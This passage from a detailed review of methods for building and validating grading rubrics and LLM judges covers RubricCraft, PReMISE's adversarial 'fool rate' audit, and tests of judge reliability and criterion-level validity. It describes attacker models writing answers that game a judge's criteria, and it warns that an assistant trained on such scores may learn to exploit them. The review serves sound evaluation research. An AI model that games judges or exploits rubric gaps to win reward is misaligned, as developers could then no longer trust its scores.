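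Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5, each completed 259 tasks, which gave 777 saved workbooks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the comparison rubrics, given only the task, the source workbook and a one-line instruction to write a grading rubric. The same judge, with the same prompt and tools, then graded the workbooks from 0 to 4 with each set of rubrics.

The study counted a workbook as wrong if fewer than 80% of its target cells matched the reference. A grade of 3.5 or more was a pass, and a grade below 3 was a fail.

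| | RubricCraft | Prompt-only rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among 312 wrong workbooks | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Fails among 190 workbooks that the benchmark's program accepts | 0% | 2.6% |
| Ties or reversals among 258 pairs that differ in accuracy | 34.1% | 53.9% |

The difference in false passes is 13 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 20 points. RubricCraft's rubrics were clearly better by this measure, though they still passed almost three in ten wrong workbooks.

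But this comparison is little help in judging whether the repair loop works. For these rubrics, RubricCraft used attempts from only one model, one at a time, so it could not compare different solutions. The unrepaired first drafts also did about as well as the repaired rubrics. On 105 wrong workbooks from GPT-6 Astra, the first drafts passed 32.7%, the repaired rubrics 32.1%, and the prompt-only rubrics 47.3%.

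Most of the advantage must therefore come from how RubricCraft writes its first draft. Unlike the prompt-only generator, its generator had a carefully designed prompt and saw how the reference workbook differed from the source. The study then used the reference to decide which workbooks were wrong, so part of the gain may come from the generator having seen information about the correct answer. Hasanbeig and colleagues also attribute the gains to the generator and the reference difference it received, not to repair on single attempts.

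### Repairs based on several models

A second experiment came closer to testing the main idea by repairing the same first drafts with the saved workbooks from all three models. This changed 29 rubrics, compared with 30 for repair based on single attempts, but only 9 rubrics changed in both cases. On the other 20, the three models had exposed problems that the single attempt missed.

AI agents reviewed 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 regressions and 4 neutral. They also concluded that the reference workbook was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks.

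This makes the usual error rate hard to interpret. On these tasks, the repaired rubrics passed 61% of the 19 GPT-6 Astra workbooks that counted as wrong, while the original drafts passed 11%. Without the review, this increase would look like a large loss of strictness. Part of it was a correction, because the new rubrics no longer required workbooks to reproduce mistakes in the reference, but the rubrics also became too lenient in places, as when a repair accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

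The same problem affects the main result, because some of the 29.5% counted as false passes may be correct workbooks that differ from a faulty reference. The figure measures disagreement with the reference, which equals error only if the reference is right.

The review is encouraging, but agents carried it out and the sample is small. The study also tested the repairs on the workbooks that had prompted them, which risks the overfitting that Szymanski and colleagues warned about. A fairer test would use attempts from a fourth model and have spreadsheet experts check the repairs.

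### PReMISE's four-part audit

PReMISE, the May 2026 framework from Roy and colleagues, tests policy rubrics using a different source of evidence, pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one. It can audit an existing rubric or derive one from the pairs. To derive one, it has a model list 5 to 15 differences between the answers in each pair, then merges similar differences into about 20 criteria.

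The audit has four parts:

- **Structural adequacy.** Three models vote on whether each criterion measures one behaviour, avoids contradictions, relies on evidence the judge has, describes concrete conditions for high and low scores, and has a clear scope. A criterion gets one point for each property, up to five.
- **Reliability.** The audit measures agreement between three judges, as well as the stability of verdicts across repeated runs and reworded criteria. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.
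- **Preference fit.** The main figure is how often a judge with the rubric picks the answer that the annotator preferred. Other measures cover how many criteria apply to a typical prompt and how far the criteria measure different things.
- **Adversarial robustness.** This is how well the rubric holds up against answers written to get a high score without deserving it.

For the adversarial test, one model reads a criterion and writes answers that try to score well while violating its purpose. The judge scores them from 0 to 10. A third model, the verifier, labels the high-scoring answers as genuine or exploiting without seeing the judge's scores. The Verified Fool Rate of a criterion r is

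VFR(r) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[J(pᵢ, xᵢ; r) ≥ τ] · E(pᵢ, xᵢ, r).

Here N is the number of attacks, 500 per criterion, and τ is the threshold for a high score, 7. The term in square brackets is 1 if the judge's score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. E is 1 if the verifier confirms the exploit. Suppose 300 of 500 answers score at least 7, and the verifier confirms that 232 of those violate the criterion's purpose. The fool rate is 232/500, or 46.4%. The other 68 high-scoring answers don't count, because an attacker may accidentally write a good answer.

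The verifier is a language model, so three people checked it on 42 answers. It flagged 22 as exploits, and a majority of the three agreed on 16 of those. It missed 3 of the 19 exploits that people identified. The rate is therefore more useful for comparing rubrics than for measuring exactly what share of attacks succeed. A more capable attacker could also find weaknesses that this one missed.

### Agreement and resistance to exploitation

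Roy and colleagues compared their rubrics with those from five other methods. Four of these also learn from preferences, while AgentEval works from task descriptions. The figures below are averages over four preference datasets:

| Rubric source | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement between judges (α) | Fool rate | Accuracy on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
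| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |

No source led on every measure. Inverse CAI had the second-highest agreement and the highest fool rate, while Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and the lowest fool rate. AgentEval had the highest agreement but a fairly low fool rate, so high agreement does not guarantee a high fool rate.

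Judges can agree because they all make the same mistake. Suppose the criterion is "The answer bases the return window on the shop's policy," and an answer mentions the policy but gives a 60-day window that the policy doesn't support. All three judges may wrongly pass the answer because mentioning the policy makes it look well supported.

Ordinary answers can hide this weakness. If most answers that mention the policy also state it correctly, a judge that only checks for the mention will usually reach the right verdict. Roy and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary answers, whereas the attacker deliberately looked for answers that seemed correct but were not.

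Comparing scores from different AI judges is a common quality check that may well reveal an unclear criterion, but it can't show that the criterion rewards the right thing. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about pancreatic cancer, assumes that two AI judges should give consistent scores if a rubric is clear and self-contained. *FinProBench* (2026), which evaluates financial agents, adds a more direct check by requiring a rubric to distinguish an expert's work from deliberately degraded or clearly weaker versions. This can catch a misreading that all judges share, but only if one of the weaker versions contains the relevant fault.

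Judging by the fool rates, PReMISE's concrete criteria were also easier to exploit than AgentEval's broad ones, because an attacker knew exactly what to imitate. Auto-Rubric was hard to exploit partly because its criteria were so narrow. On one dataset, they applied to only 3% of prompts, so the attacker often had few criteria to exploit. A rubric can therefore have a low fool rate because it rarely measures anything. Roy and colleagues recommend closing the gaps in a precise criterion instead of making it vague.

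### PReMISE's two repairs

For the first repair, PReMISE keeps a criterion only if the answer people prefer scores higher on it often enough. Brevity, for example, may distinguish many pairs of answers, but if people prefer the shorter answer only half the time, it is little help in predicting their preferences. Selecting criteria this way raised the judges' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% across four datasets, three judges and two prompt formats.

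Judges without any rubric did about as well as judges with the repaired one, so the repair achieved less than it seems. In the five combinations of judge and prompt format with a usable comparison, judges averaged 68.7% without a rubric and 68.5% with the repaired one. The sixth was not usable because DeepSeek-V3 often gave no readable answer when it had no rubric. The original rubric had therefore made the judges worse, and the repair mostly reversed that effect. Chen and colleagues warn that a rubric below a certain quality is worse than none. A rubric may still be useful for showing why an answer won, but these results do not show that it helped the judges choose.

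Most of the gain also came from one dataset, UltraFeedback, where accuracy rose by about 10 points on average, much more than on the other three. UltraFeedback's paper describes its labels as "scaled AI feedback", so much of the gain reflects a closer match to an AI system's preferences.

The second repair rewrites criteria that are easy to exploit. A model reviews cases in which the criterion led to a wrong or unstable verdict, then chooses from seven kinds of edit. These include stating when the criterion applies, listing features that should earn no credit and capping the score after a serious error. The shop could cap any answer with a false return window at 2 out of 10, however clear it was. PReMISE accepts an edit only if the fool rate falls on held-out data and reliability does not fall by more than a set amount.

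This reduced the average fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while α fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. With no limit on the loss of reliability, the fool rate fell further, to 29.9%, and α fell to 0.488. Accuracy on preferences stayed at about 65% in both cases. A developer who looked only at agreement or preferences would have missed the improvement. More than a third of the attacks still worked on the version that preserved reliability.

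Stricter criteria might also fail good answers, and the fool rate does not count those failures. PReMISE's limit on lost preference fit offers some protection. *RubricArmor* (2026), another method for repairing rubrics, uses a review agent that compares the verdicts before and after a repair, and approves the repair only if it catches the confirmed fault without excluding valid answers.

### What each method takes as correct

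Both methods need a standard for deciding which verdicts are right. RubricCraft relies on an agent's understanding of the task and on a reference solution if one exists. It also treats several models disagreeing with the rubric as a reason to doubt the rubric. PReMISE relies on annotators' preferences for selection and, for refinement, on the verifier's understanding of a criterion's purpose.

The shop's return policy shows how either choice can go wrong. Suppose all three models answer 60 days, perhaps because many other shops allow it. If RubricCraft's agents don't have the policy, they may conclude that the 30-day criterion is unfair and relax it. The same kind of regression occurred in the spreadsheet study, where a repair allowed a mistake that all three models made.

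Annotators who don't know the policy could cause the same mistake in PReMISE. They may prefer the friendly 60-day answer, so the preferred answer would often score lower on the return-window criterion. The selection step would then remove the one criterion that protects customers from false information. Roy and colleagues exclude this kind of use, since PReMISE is not designed for safety rules or other firm requirements that should override preferences.

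Both methods also derive criteria from differences between answers, so neither is likely to yield a criterion for a requirement that every answer already meets. If no version of the assistant has revealed another customer's address, neither the attempts nor the preferences will suggest a criterion against doing so. The shop has to write that criterion itself and keep it even if its row in the grid is constant.

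When they work, the two tests find different problems. Varied attempts can reveal that a criterion fails a valid answer, as happened with answer B, and the fool rate would never show this. Attacks can expose weaknesses that honest attempts don't. Finding these weaknesses matters most if the shop plans to train its assistant on the scores, because the assistant may learn to exploit them.

The policy document should be the authority on the return window, and the shop's staff should check each proposed repair against it. They should not treat the document as infallible, because the reviewers found errors in 11 of the 19 reference workbooks. If several models contradict the policy, someone should check whether it is out of date. But the shop decides how long customers have to return headphones, so agreement among models or annotators cannot settle the question.

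## What it means for a judge to be reliable

Even a well-tested specification needs a judge whose verdicts stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Many irrelevant things can change, though, and researchers use the word "reliability" for stability under each of them. Suppose the judge has failed the 60-day answer on the return-window criterion, and the shop wants to know how stable that verdict is. It can run four different tests:

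| Test | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | Only the element of chance in the judge's output | The judge, the prompt and the answer |
| Reworded prompt | The wording of the instructions | The judge, the criterion and the answer |
| Changed order or length | The order of two answers, or the number of words that express the same content | The judge, the instructions and the content of the answers |
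| Second judge | The model that does the judging | The prompt and the answer |

A judge can do well on one test and badly on the next, so "95% reliable" means little unless the reader knows what changed.

### Repeat runs

A language model picks each word from a range of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0 the model picks the most likely word, while at 1 it samples more freely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

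A judge's consistency also depends on the criterion. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 scored the coherence of summaries fairly consistently but their fluency very inconsistently. An average over several criteria can therefore hide very inconsistent scores on one of them. In the same paper, Qwen 3 reached the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested whether averaging several runs improves a judge's scores. Twelve judges scored each of 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English at least three times. One or two runs were enough for a stable score, and averaging more runs did not make it more accurate.

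### Reworded prompts

To separate the effect of wording from chance, *JudgeSense* sends each item to a judge four times, twice with one set of instructions and twice with a reworded set. One pair of prompts, for example, asks whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". The cost of rewording is

ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep,

where JSS_para is the share of items that get the same verdict under both wordings, and JSS_rep is the share that get the same verdict when the prompt is unchanged.

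The small model Llama 3 8B shows why both terms are necessary. When it rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, a repeat run reproduced every score (JSS_rep = 1.000). After rewording, only 66.8% of the scores stayed the same, so ΔJSS was −0.332. A repeat test alone would not have detected this sensitivity to wording.

The study covered 880 items and 25 judges. On average, rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points for coherence, 6 for factual accuracy, 5 for preferences between two answers and 3 for the relevance of a passage. Coherence was the only task with a five-point scale, but its drop in agreement was still the largest after the scores were reduced to two categories.

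Subtraction can also mislead when a judge's repeat agreement is low. One deployment of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same verdict on 63.0% of the coherence items when the prompt was repeated unchanged and on 62.8% when it was reworded. The difference is almost zero only because the judge was already so inconsistent with the unchanged prompt. For this reason, *JudgeSense* reports ΔJSS but draws no conclusion from it when repeat agreement is below 90%.

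Nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions require the same judgment. If "accurate" is a slightly stricter standard than "factually correct", part of the loss comes from the change in criterion rather than from the judge.

Repeating a prompt cannot correct for the effect of its wording, because an equivalent prompt may produce a different majority verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on ten questions, running each judge 20 times per question with each of two equivalent prompts. The majority verdict changed between prompts on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, but the results show that even a majority vote over 20 runs can depend on the prompt's wording.

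There is no simple rule for writing a stable prompt either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) coded 50 judge prompts for features such as length, sentence type and whether the prompt gives the judge a role. Grouping the prompts by any of these features explained agreement between models no better than grouping them at random. The shop would do better to test several wordings on its own answers than to rely on advice about prompt style.

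### Answer order and length in a study of 21 judges

Norman and colleagues ran the largest of these studies in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which of two answers people prefer, JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. Every judge ran at temperature 0 with the same prompt template, so the study did not test the effect of rewording the prompt.

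The study measured position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. Each answer appeared first half the time, so a judge that ignores position should choose the first answer in about half of its verdicts. Position bias is the difference between the judge's actual rate of choosing the first answer and one half, |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where A is the answer shown first.

Two judges combined a strong position bias with almost perfect repeatability:

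| Judge | Reliability on repeat runs (α) | Position bias | Verdicts that change when the order is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% |

Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox, but it has a simple explanation. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent across repeat runs, because the answers stay in the same order.

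MiniMax M2.7, in the last row, shows a weakness in the position bias measure. Its position bias is only a tenth of Qwen's, but swapping the order of the answers changes almost as many of its verdicts. Some of those changes are probably random, since its repeat runs were less stable. A judge may also favour the first answer on some questions and the second on others, and these preferences then cancel out in the average. The share of verdicts that change is therefore worth reporting alongside the position bias.

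The study found almost no length bias. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. This is surprisingly low, because human annotators chose the longer answer in about 70% of comparisons in the MT-Bench votes that *JudgeSense* used. Nearly all of the 21 judges agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, so they should also have tended to choose longer answers, and the correlation may not reflect this tendency.

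Even a strong correlation between answer length and the judge's verdict would not prove bias, because a longer answer may be better. A more direct test is to pad an answer without adding content and see whether the verdict changes. Norman and colleagues also warn that their result comes from a single prompt template and may not apply to other rubrics.

### Agreement and rankings in the same study

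On MT-Bench, Cohen's kappa was between 34 and 41 points lower than exact agreement with the human labels. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement and say that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance alone can't explain a gap that large. With three equally common labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give

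κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78.

The exact-agreement figure of 85% is probably so far above the kappa of 0.48 partly because it leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. That kappa corresponds to about 65% agreement over all three labels, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. So the 85% figure makes the judges look better than they are, with roughly half of the gap probably coming from the ties and the rest from the correction for chance.

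The ranking of the judges also changed from one benchmark to another. The largest shift was 14 places according to the abstract, but 15 in the detailed results, where Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Close scores explain part of the movement. On MT-Bench, the kappa scores of all 21 judges were within 13.5 points of each other, so a tiny difference could move a judge several places, whereas on JudgeBench they spread over 60 points. But the benchmarks also test different skills, and a judge that predicts people's preferences well may be poor at spotting a wrong answer.

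Norman and colleagues propose a minimum validation protocol for anyone about to use a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's α next to exact agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the system can't return a stored verdict.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
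5. If reliability on repeat runs is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol does not test rewording, which in *JudgeSense* often changed more verdicts than a repeat run did. The third step also understates the variation a user will see if the judge later runs at a higher temperature, so the shop should run its repeat test with the settings it intends to use.

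### Agreement between judges

Two judges can rank answers in nearly the same order and still give them very different scores. Sunkavalli found that all 12 judges' scores had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. On the Portuguese essays, however, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000. Correlation does not measure this difference, because adding 200 points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The difference would matter to the shop, whose answers pass at a fixed threshold of 70.

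Changing the model can also matter more than changing the prompt. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) gave one judge two versions of its instructions and got the same verdict on 92.0% of 299 conversations, whereas that judge agreed with other models on 77% to 90% of them. The test covered only one judge and one pair of prompts, and the coherence results in *JudgeSense* show that rewording can have a much larger effect.

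Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, puts runs, wordings and models into one calculation by dividing the variance of the scores according to its source. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates it on simulated data, in which three models score 120 short texts with four prompt wordings and five runs of each combination. These are the parts of the variance that affect how the texts rank:

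| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between the texts | 1.089 |
| Wordings that rank the texts differently | 0.052 |
| Models that rank the texts differently | 0.154 |
| Particular combinations of wording and model | 0.072 |
| Differences between runs | 0.108 |

The total is 1.475. A repeat run uses the same wording and model, so their effects recur and look like real differences between the texts. Reliability across repeat runs is therefore (1.475 − 0.108) / 1.475 = 0.93. If the score should also hold with another acceptable wording and model, only the first row counts as signal, and reliability falls to 1.089 / 1.475 = 0.74.

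Running one combination five times raises the second figure only to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raise it to 0.88. The simulation doesn't show how large these effects are in real judges, but the arithmetic explains why so little can be concluded from a high figure for repeat runs.

Kishore also built a length bias into the simulated judges, and none of the reliability coefficients revealed it. A bias that every model shares adds to the apparent differences between the texts and so raises reliability. The length bias became visible only when Kishore subtracted the human scores from the judges' scores and found that the difference grew with text length.

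### Item response theory

Item response theory, also from educational testing, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the students' answers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judges. The outputs being judged take the place of the students, and four versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms.

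They use a graded response model, which suits scores on an ordered scale. The probability that output j gets a score of at least k with prompt version p is

P(Yₚⱼ ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ))).

Here θⱼ is the output's estimated quality, which is the same for all versions of the prompt. The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring k or more, and αₚ is how sharply the score changes with quality.

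Suppose an answer has a quality of 0.8, and α is 2. If the threshold for a score of 4 out of 5 is 1.0 with the original prompt, the answer has a 40% chance of scoring at least 4. If replacing words in the prompt with synonyms lowers the threshold to 0.5, the chance rises to 65%. In the model, this change comes from the prompt, because the answer's quality is the same in both cases.

Two measures summarise the results. For the first, C_V, the method takes the outputs that received the same score and calculates how much their estimated quality varies. It does this for each prompt version, then divides the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. A value below 0.10 counts as consistent. The second is marginal reliability,

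ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + mean error variance),

the share of the variation in estimated quality that does not come from uncertainty in the estimates. A value above 0.7 counts as acceptable.

None of the seven judges met both standards on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o-mini had an acceptable ρ of 0.89 but a C_V of 0.60. It separated the outputs well but used its scale differently from one prompt version to the next. The contrast was stronger for judges of images, whose ρ was always at least 0.80 and whose C_V reached 1.32. More detailed instructions often lowered C_V, which suggests that a clearer specification can make a judge less sensitive to wording.

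The method can therefore show, without human labels, whether instability comes from the prompt or from weak separation of the outputs. It can't show whether the scores are right, because it estimates quality from the judge's own scores. If a judge consistently rewards length, long outputs will get high quality estimates. Choi and colleagues address this in a second phase, which compares these estimates with estimates based on human ratings.

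### What KR-20 measures

Some statistics seem to measure a judge's reliability from a single set of verdicts, with no repeat runs, reworded prompts or gold labels. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines three of them. The best known is KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937 for tests with right-or-wrong questions. For K criteria,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²),

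where pⱼ is the share of outputs that pass criterion j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The value is high when outputs that meet one criterion tend to meet the others.

KR-20 can vary with the answers being judged even when the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose such a judge applies ten criteria, and half of the answers meet each one. The sum of the item variances in the KR-20 formula is then 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If half of the answers meet every criterion and half meet none, the variance of the total scores is 25 and KR-20 is 1. If the answers are equally good overall and meet each criterion independently of the others, the variance is 2.5 and KR-20 is 0.

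Zhu found the same problem with a real judge. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions by including or leaving out statements from a ten-item checklist, which fixed the correct verdict for each item in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, returned usable output for 180, and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free gold verdicts.

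The match is partly a coincidence. If the judge's errors had been independent, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47, but they clustered in certain answers and questions, which kept the value higher. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge with 10% errors and one with 20% also got almost the same value (0.451 and 0.457), because the second graded a more varied set of answers.

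When one judge grades every answer with one prompt, its verdicts form a table with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion. Nothing in the table shows what another judge or wording would have produced, so no formula that uses only this table can separate the judge's mistakes from real features of the answers and criteria. If the judge is too lenient on every criterion for one answer, that answer looks good. If it is too lenient on one criterion for every answer, the criterion looks easy. Any other errors look like random variation.

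The other two statistics look like accuracy rates. The dependability index Φ(λ) compares how far scores are from the pass mark with and without measurement error. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would get the same result on a much larger set of similar criteria. With a pass mark of five out of ten, Zhu's results were:

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free gold verdicts |
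|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Φ(λ) | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Accuracy against gold labels | 0.928 | 1 |

On two of the statistics, the judge even gets a higher value than the verdicts that contain no errors. They are not faulty, but they answer different questions. Zhu sets out which statistic suits which question:

| Question | Suitable statistic | What it needs | Common substitute that doesn't answer it |
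|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the judge's overall pass or fail match the gold label? | Accuracy against gold labels | Gold labels | Φ(λ) or Livingston–Lewis accuracy |
| Where does the judge make mistakes, and in which direction? | False-pass and false-fail rates for each criterion | Gold labels | One reliability coefficient for the whole rubric |
| Do the verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt? | The variance between wordings | Several wordings | Agreement between repeat runs with one prompt |
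| Do the criteria rank the answers consistently? | KR-20 | The verdicts alone | KR-20 read as a property of the judge |
| Would a pass or fail survive a different sample of criteria? | Livingston–Lewis consistency and accuracy | The verdicts alone | Accuracy against gold labels |

Zhu suggests that teams without gold labels have the judge grade the same answers with several wordings. This can reveal variance in the judge even when its repeat runs are identical. Zhu has only simulated this design, and three wordings gave imprecise results, so a real study would probably need more than three. Teams with gold labels should report each coefficient next to the same coefficient computed on the gold verdicts, along with how varied the answers were.

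### The 0.7 threshold

Choi and colleagues say that a judge with low marginal reliability (ρ) "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge", and they set the acceptable level at 0.7. Zhu objects that ρ also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality. If the error variance is 0.2 and the variance in output quality is 0.8, ρ is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. If the variance in quality is only 0.2, ρ falls to 0.5, although the judge is just as precise. Using several prompts does not remove this dependence.

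Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. All seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating the understandability of chatbot replies, which suggests a shared cause, such as similar replies or the yes-or-no scale. When rating the naturalness of the replies, GPT-4o rose from 0.57 to 0.95 after the scale changed from three points to five. A change of scale would be unlikely to produce that gain if the model lacked a fundamental ability to judge.

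A low value is still a useful warning that the scores can't separate those particular outputs well. The shop should then check its answers and its scale before blaming the model.

### Which single verdicts to trust

A judge that is right 90% of the time gives no sign of which tenth of its verdicts is wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to find the doubtful verdicts without gold labels. Their method, SCUR, works with a panel of judges that choose between two answers by majority vote. It uses the probability that each judge assigns to its choice, and models the log-odds that judge j prefers answer A on item i under condition c as

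aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + random error.

The term qᵢ is the panel's shared preference on the item, aⱼ is how strongly the judge follows it, and bⱼ is the judge's general leaning towards A. The last two terms are the effects of a changed condition, such as a different answer order or a stricter rubric, on the whole panel and on that judge in particular. SCUR then derives three warning signs:

- **Uncertainty:** the panel as a whole has no clear preference.
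- **Mismatch:** a judge is unsure, or its probability differs from what the other judges' responses predict.
- **Sensitivity:** the preference changes when the order or the rubric changes.

Each sign becomes a percentile z between 0 and 1, based on a separate set of unlabelled items, and the three percentiles form a risk score:

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3).

In one example, 80% of the judges chose answer A, but the percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833. The risk score was 0.955, high enough to send the item to a person for review. The gold label was B, so most of the judges were wrong.

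Across five benchmarks, SCUR gave a wrong verdict a higher risk score than a correct one about 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best simpler method and 50% for guessing. The panels' majority verdicts were wrong on about 27% of items. In the half that SCUR rated safest, 14.7% were wrong, compared with 17.4% in the half that the simpler method rated safest. SCUR was also the best of the methods at finding errors when at least 80% of the judges agreed.

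This is enough to decide which verdicts a person should check first, but not enough to justify accepting the rest unchecked. On Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes on chatbot answers, almost one in five of the verdicts that SCUR rated safest still disagreed with the gold label. The method also needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which most providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not make available.

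Ba and colleagues acknowledge that a low risk score does not guarantee a correct verdict, especially when the judges share a bias. If every judge confidently prefers the friendly 60-day answer to a curt one that says 30 days, regardless of answer order or rubric wording, SCUR will give the verdict a low risk score.

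## Whether a judge's verdict tracks the criterion

A judge can pass every stability test in the previous section and still give the wrong verdict each time. Criterion-level validity is the degree to which a judge's verdicts on one criterion match whether outputs meet it. The total score is a poor measure of this because wrong verdicts can cancel out.

Suppose the shop's assistant gives another customer the right return window and explains how to start a return, but is rude. The judge overlooks both the rudeness and the instructions:

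| Criterion | Points | Correct verdict | Verdict given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has fewer than 120 words | 20 | Pass | Pass |
| Gives 30 days as the return window for electronics | 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Tells the customer how to start a return | 15 | Pass | Fail |
| Addresses the customer politely | 15 | Fail | Pass |
| **Score** | | **85** | **85** |

The score is right, although two of the four verdicts are wrong. If the shop compared only the judge's totals with those of its staff, the judge would look perfect. A developer who relied on the separate verdicts would add instructions that the answer already contains and fail to fix the rudeness.

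Errors can also cancel across answers. In the first section's example of 100 answers, the judge passed five that it should have failed and failed five that it should have passed, so its pass rate of 90% was correct. Testing criterion-level validity requires a gold label for each answer on each criterion.

### Accuracy on single criteria

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, which contains 2,458 such labels. Each item pairs one output with one criterion. The output is a research report in 1,615 items and the full record of a coding agent's work in the other 843. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the coding records about 49,400.

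The criteria came from existing benchmarks. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of them as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the latest information that didn't specify a date. A hired team and an internal group then labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

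Eighteen models judged the same items. The main measure is balanced accuracy, averaged over four criterion categories. Plain accuracy would be misleading for the coding records, because 698 of the 843 labels are passes.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
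| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges come close to the human average, and Gemini slightly exceeds it on research reports. But the comparison favours the human annotators, because the gold labels came from their own. Whenever the two groups of annotators agreed, both counted as correct, even if both had made the same mistake. On the coding records, the human average combines two groups that were more than eight points apart, and the hired team was five points ahead of GPT-5.4.

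These figures describe judges from spring 2026, and newer models may do better. The criteria were also unusually clear, because Peng and colleagues had removed the ambiguous ones that a typical rubric still contains.

A judge's accuracy also varies with the kind of criterion. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on criteria about format but 86.4 on those about logic. On coding records, the hardest criteria concerned tool use and standing rules, such as a project's conventions. The median judge scored about 76 on each of these, and about 81 on planning and on whether the agent did the requested task. A criterion about tool use can require a judge to check every tool call in a very long record.

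The scores for single categories are rough, however. Only about 92 coding items concern tool use. If about a sixth of them are fails, as in the whole coding set, one more false pass would lower a judge's score in that category by about three points.

There is less evidence about short conversations, which are closer to the shop's case. RubricEval, a 2026 benchmark from Pan and colleagues, tests verdicts on single criteria in short chats, but Peng and colleagues describe its human annotation as limited.

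### Partial credit and added requirements

Peng and colleagues read wrong verdicts from several leading models and found two main types of error. In the first, the judge accepts partial evidence as if the output met the whole criterion. One criterion required a table row to give a study's title, its F-test and its treatment of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead.

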